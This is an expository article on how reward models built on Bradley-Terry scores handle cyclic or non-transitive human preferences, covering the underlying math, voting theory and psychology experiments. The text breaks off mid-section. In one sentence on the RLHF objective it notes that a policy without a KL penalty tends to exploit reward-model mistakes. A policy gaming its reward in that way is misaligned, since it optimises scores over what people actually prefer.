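# Training neural networks on non-transitive preferences: what they learn and what graceful failure would mean

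## Preference comparisons, reward models and cycles

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are non-transitive, or cyclic, if that person instead prefers C to A. This matters in practice because companies train language models (neural networks that write text) partly on human preferences, and the usual method begins by turning those preferences into scores. A second network, the reward model, assigns each response a single number. No three numbers can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so a reward model trained on cyclic preferences has to get some of them wrong.

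### Why developers collect comparisons

People can easily judge many tasks that are hard to specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made scoring rule. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. About 900 choices were enough. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. Training the model to predict comparisons also worked much better than training it to predict scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

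The same format carried over to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. For example, a prompt might ask why the sky is blue. The preferred response might explain the scattering of light in two sentences, while the rejected one might run to a page and get the physics wrong. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or the strength of the preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns against treating such records as ground truth, since a hurried labeler may reward a confident but false answer.

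*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model that followed written instructions. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. Any two contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. AI models now also supply many of the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that academic studies find these labels perform about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

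### From comparisons to a score

Because labelers disagree, a reward model predicts the probability that a labeler will prefer one response to another. If 80 percent of labelers prefer response A to response B, the odds in favour of A are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Log odds are zero at an even split and change sign when A and B swap places.

The Bradley-Terry model is the rule that the log odds equal the difference between two scores:

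ln [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

Solving for the probability gives the logistic function of the gap, usually written σ:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A score gap of ln 4 therefore means a preference probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Predictions depend only on score gaps, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the rule to Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess's Elo ratings are closely related, and Christiano and colleagues used them to explain their own method. The difference in reward between two clips estimates the chance that a person picks one over the other, just as the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

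In a reward model, a neural network supplies the score. Lambert describes the default design. Developers take a language model, feed it the prompt and the response together, and pass its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) through one added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

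Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and r is the network's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. It adds that developers value the Bradley-Terry model because its loss is simple, not because it captures every source of variation in people's preferences.

For the pair that labelers split 80 to 20, a gap of ln 4 gives a loss of 0.22 on each record where A won and 1.61 on each record where B won, for an average of 0.50. A gap of zero gives an average of 0.69, and a gap of 3, which means predicting A about 95 percent of the time, gives 0.65. The average is lowest at exactly ln 4, so with enough data, training on one pair on its own recovers the true probability. Non-transitive preferences can prevent this only when there are at least three options.

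The scores then steer the language model. In the recipe that Ouyang and colleagues followed, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, then fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and finally had the language model generate fresh responses and adjusted it so that they earned higher scores. This whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and in the last stage researchers call the language model the policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the goal of that stage as

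maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The second term is a penalty weighted by β. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy would tend to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

In this stage the policy is trained only on scores, so it cannot recover any information about the comparisons that the scores have lost. Direct preference optimization is one of the newer methods that do not use a separate reward model, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that it still converts pairs into individual scores using the Bradley-Terry rule. RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on raw text. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with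 checkable solutions, and says it is used mostly for style and other preferences that are hard to measure. In those areas there is no answer key for catching bad scores.

### Transitivity, and what a circle does to a score

Transitivity means slightly different things for a person, a group and a table of probabilities. A person's choices are transitive if, whenever they choose A over B and B over C, they also choose A over C. A group's preferences are transitive if, whenever a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, a majority also prefers A to C. A group can fail this test even when each member's preferences are transitive, because different people can make up each majority.

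Transitivity can be stronger or weaker when preferences are probabilities. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.8. Weak stochastic transitivity, as defined in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026), requires only that they prefer A to C with probability at least 0.5. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.8, the larger of the two starting probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still and fixes the exact value. Score gaps add in this model, so odds multiply, and the odds of A over C must be 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 16/17 or about 0.94. Data without cycles can therefore still fail to fit the model.

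If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8, even the weak condition fails. Matching the first two preferences requires s(A) to exceed s(B) by ln 4 and s(B) to exceed s(C) by ln 4, so s(A) must exceed s(C) by 2 ln 4. But the third preference requires s(C) to exceed s(A) by ln 4, so no three scores can match all three probabilities. They can't even match the directions of the preferences, because that would require s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A).

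A bigger network cannot represent cycles either, because it still gives each response one score regardless of which response it is compared with. Replacing the logistic function with a different curve does not help. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that strong stochastic transitivity holds for a broad family of models based on score differences, including Bradley-Terry. The paper uses rock-paper-scissors as an example of preferences that no set of scores can represent, and explains the limit by counting. A full table of preferences among n options contains n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities, while the scores provide only n − 1 free numbers. That is three against two for three options, and 4,950 against 99 for 100 options.

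A cycle in this sense is a property of probabilities, so a few contradictory labels do not establish one. If three responses are equally good and labelers in effect toss a coin on each pair, one label per pair will give a circular result a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes). The format of the data can also hide a real cycle. When a labeler ranks four responses, the six comparisons derived from that ranking can never contradict each other, even if the same labeler would have given circular answers when judging the pairs one at a time.

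### Picking a winner from a table

When preferences are a table of probabilities, "the best option" has more than one meaning. Much of the vocabulary for these meanings comes from voting theory through research on dueling bandits, which studies algorithms that learn by choosing pairs of options to compare. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) say that one option beats another if it wins their direct comparison with probability above one half. They note that what counts as optimal is far less obvious than with numerical rewards, partly because the preferences may contain cycles.

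The table below uses invented numbers. Each entry is the probability that people prefer the row option to the column option.

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.25 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to every other option, two at a time. Here that is A. The Borda score is an option's average probability of winning against the others, and by that measure B comes first, because it crushes C and loses to A only narrowly. (Some authors, as in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024), include an option's even match against itself in the average, which changes the scores but not their order.)

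The preferences in this table contain no cycle, since A beats B and both beat C, but the Condorcet and Borda winners still differ. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score wherever strong stochastic transitivity holds, as it does under Bradley-Terry. The table violates that condition, which would require A to beat C with probability 0.9 or more.

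There is dispute over whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner should count as the best option. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives an example in which one option, the Condorcet winner, wins every comparison with probability 0.51, while a second option loses to the first with probability 0.51 and always beats the rest. With ten options, their Borda scores are 0.51 and about 0.94, so the second is the Borda winner. The paper favors the Borda winner in cases like this, partly because a small error in estimating a probability of 0.51 can make the Condorcet winner appear to lose a comparison. The objection is that people who see only these two options will choose the first slightly more often. A Borda winner always exists, although it may be tied with others. In the three-option cycle with win probabilities of 0.8, each option has a Borda score of (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and there is no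 Condorcet winner.

The Borda scores in the table give every pair of options equal weight, but the sampling distribution, which is how often each pair is compared in the training data, is seldom even. Suppose that 80 percent of the comparisons are between A and B, with 10 percent for each of the other pairs. A still wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but B now wins only about 46 percent, because most of its comparisons are against A. Counting raw wins therefore ranks A first, whereas even sampling would have put B first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

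Developers shape this distribution, intentionally or not. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, mostly showed people the pairs on which several copies of their reward predictor disagreed most. With language models, labelers see only a handful of the enormous number of possible responses to a prompt, so the comparisons cover little of the range however developers choose the pairs.

### Two questions about cyclic data

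Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences violate the transitivity that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and Lambert lists as an open question whether pairwise comparisons capture preferences as intended. Training still continues when the preferences contain a cycle. The loss falls, and the network gives each response a score, but these scores look like those learned from transitive preferences.

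A network trained on cyclic preferences still learns some set of scores. It should be possible to work out which scores it learns, how they depend on the sampling distribution, and whether the errors stay with the options in the cycle or spread to others. Jan Hendrik Kirchner explored a version of this problem with a small network in a 2022 forum post. A second question is which ways of failing would be acceptable. In the cycle of 80 percent preferences, a model that gives each option a single score must put at least one of the three preferences at even odds or worse. It could score all three options equally, or it could rank them with confidence and reverse one preference outright. Equal scores don't push a policy trained on them toward any of the three, while the confident ranking pushes it toward an option that 80 percent of people would trade for one of the others.

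## When a single score can represent a set of preferences

No set of scores can represent circular preferences, but a Bradley-Terry model can also fail on preferences that contain no circle. If the scores only have to give the preferred response in each pair a higher value, such scores exist whenever the majority preferences are transitive. If they also have to reproduce each probability, the log odds must satisfy an exact equation that transitive preferences can easily violate.

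### Matching the order

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the easier standard in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. By their definition, a reward model captures a set of preferences if it always gives the higher score to the response that a majority prefers. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter, so the definition covers every model that ranks responses by a single number. They prove that a reward model can meet this standard if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

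When there are no cycles, the number of other options each option beats can serve as its score. If A beats B, then A also beats everything B beats. A's score is higher because it counts all of those options plus B.

The theorem assumes that no pair splits exactly evenly. Suppose people prefer B to C and C to A but are evenly divided between A and B. Scores with B > C > A meet the definition, which sets no condition on ties, but no scores can respect both majorities and also be equal for A and B. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) counts this pattern as intransitive because it requires weak stochastic transitivity, the weakest condition that guarantees an overall ranking with ties allowed. Exact ties should be rare in a large population, but they are common in datasets with only a few labels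 per pair.

If there are no ties, checking the options three at a time is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that any set containing a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. With ties, this check can miss a cycle. If people are evenly divided between A and C and between B and D, the four-option cycle contains no cycle of three.

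### Matching the probabilities

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition for reproducing the probabilities. Write L(A, B) for the log odds that people prefer A to B, and add up the log odds around a loop:

cycle sum = L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A)

A Bradley-Terry model can match every probability in the data if and only if this sum is zero for every loop, including loops of four or more options. The scores are then unique, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them. The result requires every probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, since a unanimous preference has infinite log odds, which no finite score gap can match. It also requires a chain of comparisons linking any two options.

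It is easy to see that scores make the sum zero:

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0

Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, a single score per option can represent them. One option gets a score of zero, and every other option's score is the sum of the log odds along any path of comparisons from it to the first. All paths from an option give the same total, because going out along one and back along another would otherwise make a loop with a nonzero sum. The difference between any two options' scores therefore equals their log odds.

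*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this condition to bartering goods in a market with fixed exchange rates. One list of prices can explain all the rates only if nobody can gain by trading around a loop. The odds correspond to exchange rates, so the odds around any loop must multiply to 1.

Sometimes the way developers build a dataset guarantees that the condition holds. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry score fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of how often the winning source produces it relative to the losing source. This happens when developers take every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected one from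 a weak model. Such data pass the cycle test regardless of how people would have judged the same pairs, so passing it is not evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

### Preferences with an order but no Bradley-Terry score

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.9. This would happen if everyone ranked the three responses A, B, C and one label in ten were a mistake. The order is consistent, and the preferences even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But under Bradley-Terry, odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 81/82, or about 0.988, rather than 0.9. The cycle sum is ln 9 + ln 9 − ln 9 = ln 9, or about 2.20, rather than zero, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these preferences exactly.

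In this case a model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison still ranks A above B and B above C, and only its probabilities are wrong. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that the ranking can be wrong too. It studies games in which player 1 beats both opponents with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities exceed one half, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3. But when γ is close to 0.5 and δ is close to 1, a fitted Elo score, which uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry, puts player 2 above player 1. The table of invented preferences in the previous section has this form, with γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison in that table ranks B first, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others.

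Xing gets nearly the same numbers in an example with labelers who have limited attention. Responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A majority of labelers favors the better response in every pair, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the difference between A and either of them. In one version of the example, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, or probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.88. The fitted model again ranks B above A.

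So when there are no majority cycles, some score is guaranteed to have the right order. But Bradley-Terry training selects the scores that best match the probabilities, and those may give a different order. Although Liu and colleagues present their theorem as a limit on what reward models can represent, models trained in the usual way face a tighter limit.

### Splitting preferences into two parts

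When the cycle sums are not zero, the log odds can still be separated into a transitive part, which score differences can express, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. Jiang and colleagues do this with the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, which treats the log odds as flows between options and splits them into a transitive part that runs downhill and a cyclic part that circulates.

Suppose each pair of three options is compared equally often, and the log odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. These preferences form a cycle, and their log odds sum to 3.6. Dividing that sum equally among the three pairs gives each a cyclic part of 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 from each log odds value leaves the transitive part.

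| | Log odds | Cyclic part | Transitive part | Probability in the data | Probability from the transitive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| C over A | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Sum | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | | |

The transitive part sums to zero around the cycle, so scores can match it. Scores of 0.8 for A, 0.2 for C and 0 for B match it and give the ranking A, C, B. That ranking reverses two of the three majority preferences, B over C and C over A. The ranking A, B, C would reverse only C over A, the weakest of the three.

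The decomposition gives a different ranking because it finds the score differences closest to the log odds in squared distance, regardless of whether they preserve the direction of each preference. When people have compared every pair equally often, each option's score is its average log odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. A's score is (2 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.47, C's is −0.13, and B's is −0.33. These are the same scores as before with a constant subtracted. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as a generalization of the Borda count that also works when some comparisons are missing.

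The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the original log odds. Here the total is 4 + 1 + 0.36 = 5.36. The transitive part contributes 1.04 and the cyclic part 4.32, or 81 percent of the total. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the cyclic part with any ranking as a "certificate of reliability", and by that measure the ranking A, C, B is not very reliable.

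A trained model would learn slightly different scores. Okahara and colleagues point out that fitting Bradley-Terry to wins and losses matches probabilities, which are a nonlinear (logistic) function of the differences between scores. When fitted to equal numbers of each of the three comparisons in the table, the model keeps the order A, C, B but puts A only about 0.52 above B, compared with 0.8 in the decomposition. The two sets of scores agree closely only when all the preferences are weak.

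### How a cyclic part can stay hidden

The decomposition also explains how preferences can have a clear order and still fail the cycle test. In the example with three probabilities of 0.9, the cyclic part runs from A to B to C and back to A, and is 2.20/3, or about 0.73, on each pair. The transitive part favors A over C by 2.93, while the cyclic part favors C over A by only 0.73, so no majority cycle appears. With three options, a majority cycle appears only if the cyclic part is larger than every score gap that opposes it. In the table above, the cyclic part is 1.2 and the largest opposing gap is 0.6, so a majority cycle appears.

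In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, Zwicker (1991) worked out this masking effect for elections, using mathematics from the analysis of electrical circuits. Zwicker used margins instead of log odds. A margin is the number of voters who prefer one candidate minus the number who prefer the other. With three candidates, the margins split into a part that circulates equally around the candidates and a part that comes from differences in their Borda counts.

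Even a single voter with a consistent ranking contributes a cyclic part. A voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C adds +1 to A over B, +1 to B over C and −1 to C over A. These sum to 1, so the cyclic part is 1/3 on each pair. The remainder is 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, which outweighs the cyclic part on every pair, so the voter's preferences don't form a cycle. If a second voter ranks the candidates B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, the three cyclic parts run in the same direction and add up to 1 on each pair, while the remainders cancel. The group then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

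The size of the cyclic part depends on the scale, however. Preferences of 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 16/17 for A over C fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so their log odds have no cyclic part. Measured as margins (the share in favor minus the share against), the same preferences give 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.88 = 0.32 around the loop. A nonzero cyclic part therefore shows only that differences between scores cannot reproduce the numbers on the chosen scale, and the preferences may still be transitive. Log odds are the right scale for judging a Bradley-Terry model because the model's score differences have to match them.

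### Counting the dimensions

Scores can set only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 log odds among n options. The cyclic part accounts for the rest, which Okahara and colleagues give as (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions. That is one dimension for three options, three for four and 4,851 for 100. Scores therefore cover 2/n of the dimensions, which is two thirds for three options and 2 percent for 100.

This count shows only how much a score could miss. If people's preferences mostly follow one shared standard of quality, nearly all of the variation may lie in the few dimensions that scores can express. Finding out how much a score does miss requires measuring the cyclic part. When the data cover every pair, only the loops of three that pass through one chosen option need to be checked. For 100 options there are 4,851 of these loops, the same as the number of cyclic dimensions, and if they all sum to zero, so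 does every other loop.

Real datasets seldom cover every pair. If people have compared m pairs and the comparisons connect all n options, there are m − n + 1 independent loops. Xing's analysis of votes between chatbots covers 32 models and 74 pairs, so it has 43 independent loops. With only n − 1 pairs there are no loops, and Bradley-Terry fits any set of probabilities perfectly. The same problem arises when each prompt has one preferred and one rejected response, because the cycle test then cannot fail, however people would have judged other pairs of responses. A good fit on such data is weak evidence that a single score is appropriate.

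Checking the options three at a time can also miss a cycle when some pairs have not been compared. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options whose log odds sum to zero around every complete triangle but not around the loop through all six. They call this inconsistency the harmonic component, and it can exist only when some comparisons are missing. They distinguish it from inconsistency within triangles because the two can affect a ranking differently. People's collective preferences might be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost everyone prefers the second group to the first. A ranking would then be reliable between the groups but not within them. If the inconsistency runs around long loops instead, even comparisons between distant options become doubtful.

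### The cost of forcing a score

Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones. The constant reflects disagreement among labelers, which no model can remove. The lowest KL divergence that any scores can reach measures the information lost by using scores at all. Xing proves that when all the log odds are small,

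information lost per comparison ≈ 1/8 × average of (cyclic part)²

where the average weights each pair by how often people compare it. The one-eighth comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near even odds, an error of d in the log odds changes the probability by about d/4. The KL divergence between two probabilities near one half is about twice the square of their difference, and 2 × (d/4)² = d²/8.

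The cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8, makes a demanding test because its log odds are not small. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the transitive part is zero and the cyclic part is ln 4, or about 1.39, on each pair. The approximation gives 1.39²/8, or 0.240 nats per comparison. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The best scores are all equal, so the model predicts 0.5 for every pair, and the exact loss of information is

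0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats

The approximation is therefore about 25 percent too high. Repeating the calculation for cycles of other strengths shows where it breaks down.

| Probability of each preference in the cycle | Exact loss (nats) | One-eighth approximation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.603 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 2.639 |

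The loss from equal scores never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but the approximation grows without limit as preferences become stronger. The approximation therefore works well for mild preferences and is useless for near-unanimous ones. The preferences in Xing's chatbot votes are mild, with a loss of 0.0034 bits per comparison against a predicted 0.0038.

The loss also depends on how often people compare each pair. For the earlier log odds of 2, 1 and 0.6, the cyclic part is 1.2 on each pair under equal sampling, which gives an approximate loss of 0.18 nats and an exact loss of about 0.14. If 80 percent of the comparisons are between A and B and 10 percent are on each of the other pairs, the cycle sum is still 3.6, but it is divided unevenly, with 0.21 on A and B and 1.69 on each of the other pairs. The approximate average loss drops to 0.076 nats because the model's largest errors are now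 on pairs that seldom appear in the data.

A developer can't tell from the training loss alone whether a single score can represent the preferences. In the cycle where each of three responses is preferred to the next 80 percent of the time, a model free to predict each pair separately would reach a loss of 0.50, while the best single scores are all equal and reach only 0.69. But 0.69 is also the lowest possible loss when labelers are indifferent among all three responses, and in that case equal scores are correct. The pairwise win rates distinguish the two cases, because they are close to 80 percent around the cycle and close to 50 percent when labelers are indifferent.

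## Where cycles in preference data come from and how common they are

Preference data can contain cycles even if nobody's preferences are circular. People with consistent opinions can produce a cycle by disagreeing with each other, and uneven attention can distort one person's consistent judgments into a cycle. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about whether individuals also have circular preferences. The frequency of cycles is harder to estimate because ordinary mistakes produce circular answers too.

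### Groups with consistent members

The three voters in Zwicker's election example could just as well be annotators ranking three responses to the same prompt.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Majorities again prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. If a third of a large population holds each ranking, each preference in the cycle has a probability of 2/3 and the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from 1785.

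Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no one has a full ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equal groups, each with one firm preference. With the options relabeled, the first group always prefers A to B, the second always prefers B to C, and the third always prefers C to A. Each group is indifferent between the options in the other two pairs. The probability of preferring A to B is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and the same is true for B over C and C over A.

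There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps from A to B to C and back to A, so in any mixture of consistent rankings

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The strongest evenly balanced cycle among three options therefore has probabilities of 2/3. The probabilities in the 80 percent cycle used in earlier sections add up to 2.4, which is above the limit of 2, so disagreement among people with consistent rankings could not produce it. Some people would need to have cyclic preferences themselves, or judge different pairs in different ways. Longer cycles can have stronger preferences. With five options, consistent rankings can produce a cycle in which every preference has a probability of 80 percent.

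Liu and colleagues study how likely majority cycles are. For three responses, they randomly chose what share of labelers held each of the six possible rankings, and about 6 percent of the draws gave a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses, n, grows:

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem requires at least three labelers, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In a more general version, every response has a weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed limits as n grows.

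As the number of responses grows, the chance of finding at least one cycle among them approaches certainty, but the share of triples that are cyclic need not grow. With three labelers and equally likely rankings, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings make a given triple cyclic, or 5.6 percent, regardless of how many other responses there are. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so on average between six and seven of them will be cyclic.

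The theorem gives good reason to expect cycles in the majority votes of small panels, but less reason to expect them in large populations. In the weighted version, a labeler ranks response i above response j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry rule, with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so a scalar reward model fits the population of labelers perfectly. Cycles appear only because a few labelers are an unreliable sample of that population. If the weights all differ, adding enough labelers will make the cycles among any fixed set of responses disappear. Cycles that survive in a large population require patterned disagreement like that of the three annotators, and how common that is can only be determined from data.

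### Individuals who choose in circles

The best-known evidence that individuals make circular choices is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky started from a sensible-sounding rule, which he calls a lexicographic semiorder. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise, so the employer picks the higher-scoring candidate only if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. If three candidates score 120, 123 and 126 and have six, four and two years of experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by six points.

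In the first experiment, students chose between five gambles, two at a time. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles but the better odds between the first and last gambles. Each then chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, over five weekly sessions.

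Six of the eight students had circular majority choices, and every violation was in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize 75 to 85 percent of the time in each neighboring pair, but chose the gamble with the best odds over the one with the largest prize 85 percent of the time. By Tversky's statistical test, five students violated weak stochastic transitivity.

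In the second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants using percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen passed the screening, and Tversky designed new applicants for them based on the size of the ability differences they seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of their triples were circular. Tversky estimated that noisy but transitive preferences would have given 20 percent, and the lexicographic semiorder 30 percent. None of the students had noticed the contradictions.

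We can't estimate how common circular preferences are from these experiments, because Tversky selected both the people and the options to bring them out. His stated aim was to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all, after several earlier studies had found no significant violations of transitivity. The choice of options made a large difference. Of another 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original set of gambles, but only six did when the probabilities were further apart.

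Tversky describes two ways to choose between options. One is to add up the merits of each option separately and compare the totals, which is always transitive and is essentially what a scalar reward model does. The other is to compare the options feature by feature and add up the advantages. Tversky proves that, with three or more features, this second method is always transitive only if each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. Someone who ignores small differences, or gives large ones extra weight, will have a cycle among some set of options even if they take every feature into account. Tversky also argues that people are more likely to judge options as wholes when they see them one at a time. Labelers usually see two responses side by side, which makes it easy to compare them feature by feature, so this way of collecting preferences may encourage judgments that a scalar score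 cannot represent.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that choices like these reveal circular preferences. They describe an academic adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her order of preference is A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. Over a term, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, but her preferences are transitive on any given day. This is the three-annotator example with days in place of people, and the three probabilities again can't sum to more than 2.

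Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether mixtures of consistent rankings could explain 107 data sets, each pooling answers from many participants. Twelve fell outside the limits for such mixtures, but only four did so significantly at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. They put little weight on this result because some of the studies let people revise earlier answers or did not separate related questions, which may break the test's assumption that choices are independent. Pooling could also hide real cycles, since people whose preferences cycle in opposite directions cancel each other out.

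Even the student with the striking choices in Tversky's first experiment is a less clear-cut case by this standard. The student chose the gamble with the largest prize over the middle one 70 percent of the time, and the middle one over the gamble with the best odds 60 percent of the time. If the student always had some consistent ranking, both preferences must have held together at least 30 percent of the time, so the student should have chosen the largest prize over the best odds at least that often. The student did so 15 percent of the time, but with 20 choices per pair, that shortfall is only about one standard error.

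Researchers who reanalyzed Tversky's data have reached conflicting conclusions. As Regenwetter and colleagues recount, Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985 that only one of the violations was significant once they corrected the test. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models using Bayesian methods and reached a conclusion favorable to Tversky, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixtures of consistent rankings. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, attribute the continuing controversy to Tversky's analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order.

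Later evidence has also weakened Tversky's explanation. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder, although people could still choose in circles for some other reason. The subject remains open. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people weigh all the features with ones in which they do not.

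The dispute matters less for reward models than for psychology. A reward model learns from choice frequencies, and no single score per option can reproduce a two-thirds cycle, whether the cycle comes from circular preferences or changing priorities. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A model given the day as an input could predict every choice the adviser made by assigning each place one score for that day.

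### Uneven attention

Xing describes another way for consistent values to produce inconsistent data. Labelers see some differences easily and miss others, so the log odds depend on more than how much better one response is:

L(A, B) = default(A, B) + attention(A, B) × [v(A) − v(B)]

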